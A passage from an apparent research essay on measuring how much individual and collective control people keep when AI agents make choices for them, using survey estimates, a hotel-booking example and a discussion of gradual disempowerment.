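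A study of moderate size could detect a large loss of control. Suppose researchers estimate h at 0.9 and f at 0.6 from 400 tasks each, and 72 percent of 1,000 people in a separate survey report control. Edwards and colleagues' formula then gives an estimate of 0.40 for t, with a standard error of about 0.07. This would distinguish 40 percent from 80 percent, but not from 50 percent. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because each person would contribute several tasks.

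The survey would be useful even if the copies already show how much control people have, because running the copies requires access to the agent and a good deal of computing, whereas a survey can reach users of every product. But the survey would still depend on its respondents being similar to the people in the study. Sharma and colleagues had a related problem when they studied conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common over that period, but the researchers could not say why, partly because the kinds of people giving ratings may have changed. Surveying the same people every year would reduce this problem.

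Such a study has little precedent. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* points out that researchers can tell whether someone's sense of control is an illusion only if they know how much control that person has and can adjust it, which is almost never possible outside the laboratory. AI agents may be an exception, because researchers can run the same task again with a different instruction.

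### Individual control and collective influence

Even an accurate survey of individual control would not show how much influence people have together. Suppose a million people book hotels through the same agent, and 95 percent accept its first suggestion. Each of them controls where she stays, because she could have asked for a different hotel. But whoever sets the agent's ranking can redirect up to 950,000 bookings. If the ranking favours large chains, small hotels may close even though no traveller wanted them to.

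Whether these travellers count as influential depends on which outcome one measures. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this explicit in its formula for empowerment, which includes a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future that matter. A traveller has a great deal of empowerment if the sensor picks out her own room, but almost none if it picks out which hotels stay in business.

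Adding up individual influence does not solve the problem, because a group's influence can be smaller or larger than the sum of its members' influence. In a hallway with a light switch at each end, each of two people can turn the light on or off if the other leaves her switch alone, so each has 1 bit of influence. Together they also have only 1 bit, because the light has only two states. In an election, a single vote almost never changes the result, but the voters together decide it. People could therefore truthfully report having almost no influence even in a country where the public has a great deal.

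People could also lose collective influence through changes that no survey of users would pick up. Sharma and colleagues summarise a 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues, known as gradual disempowerment, that as AI systems take over work and the making of culture, people become less central to the economy and other institutions, and so have less power to keep those institutions in line with human values. Sharma and colleagues add that teams of people and AI may displace people working alone before AI displaces people entirely. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects their members' values less well, competition could spread that loss, even though a worker in such a team might still control her own tasks.

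To measure collective influence, researchers would have to change what many people want at the same time. In a simulated travel market, they could have a tenth of the users start asking for small hotels, then see whether the AI agents changed their suggestions to everyone else and whether more small hotels stayed open. Users' reports of control over their own bookings could be the same whether or not those changes occurred.
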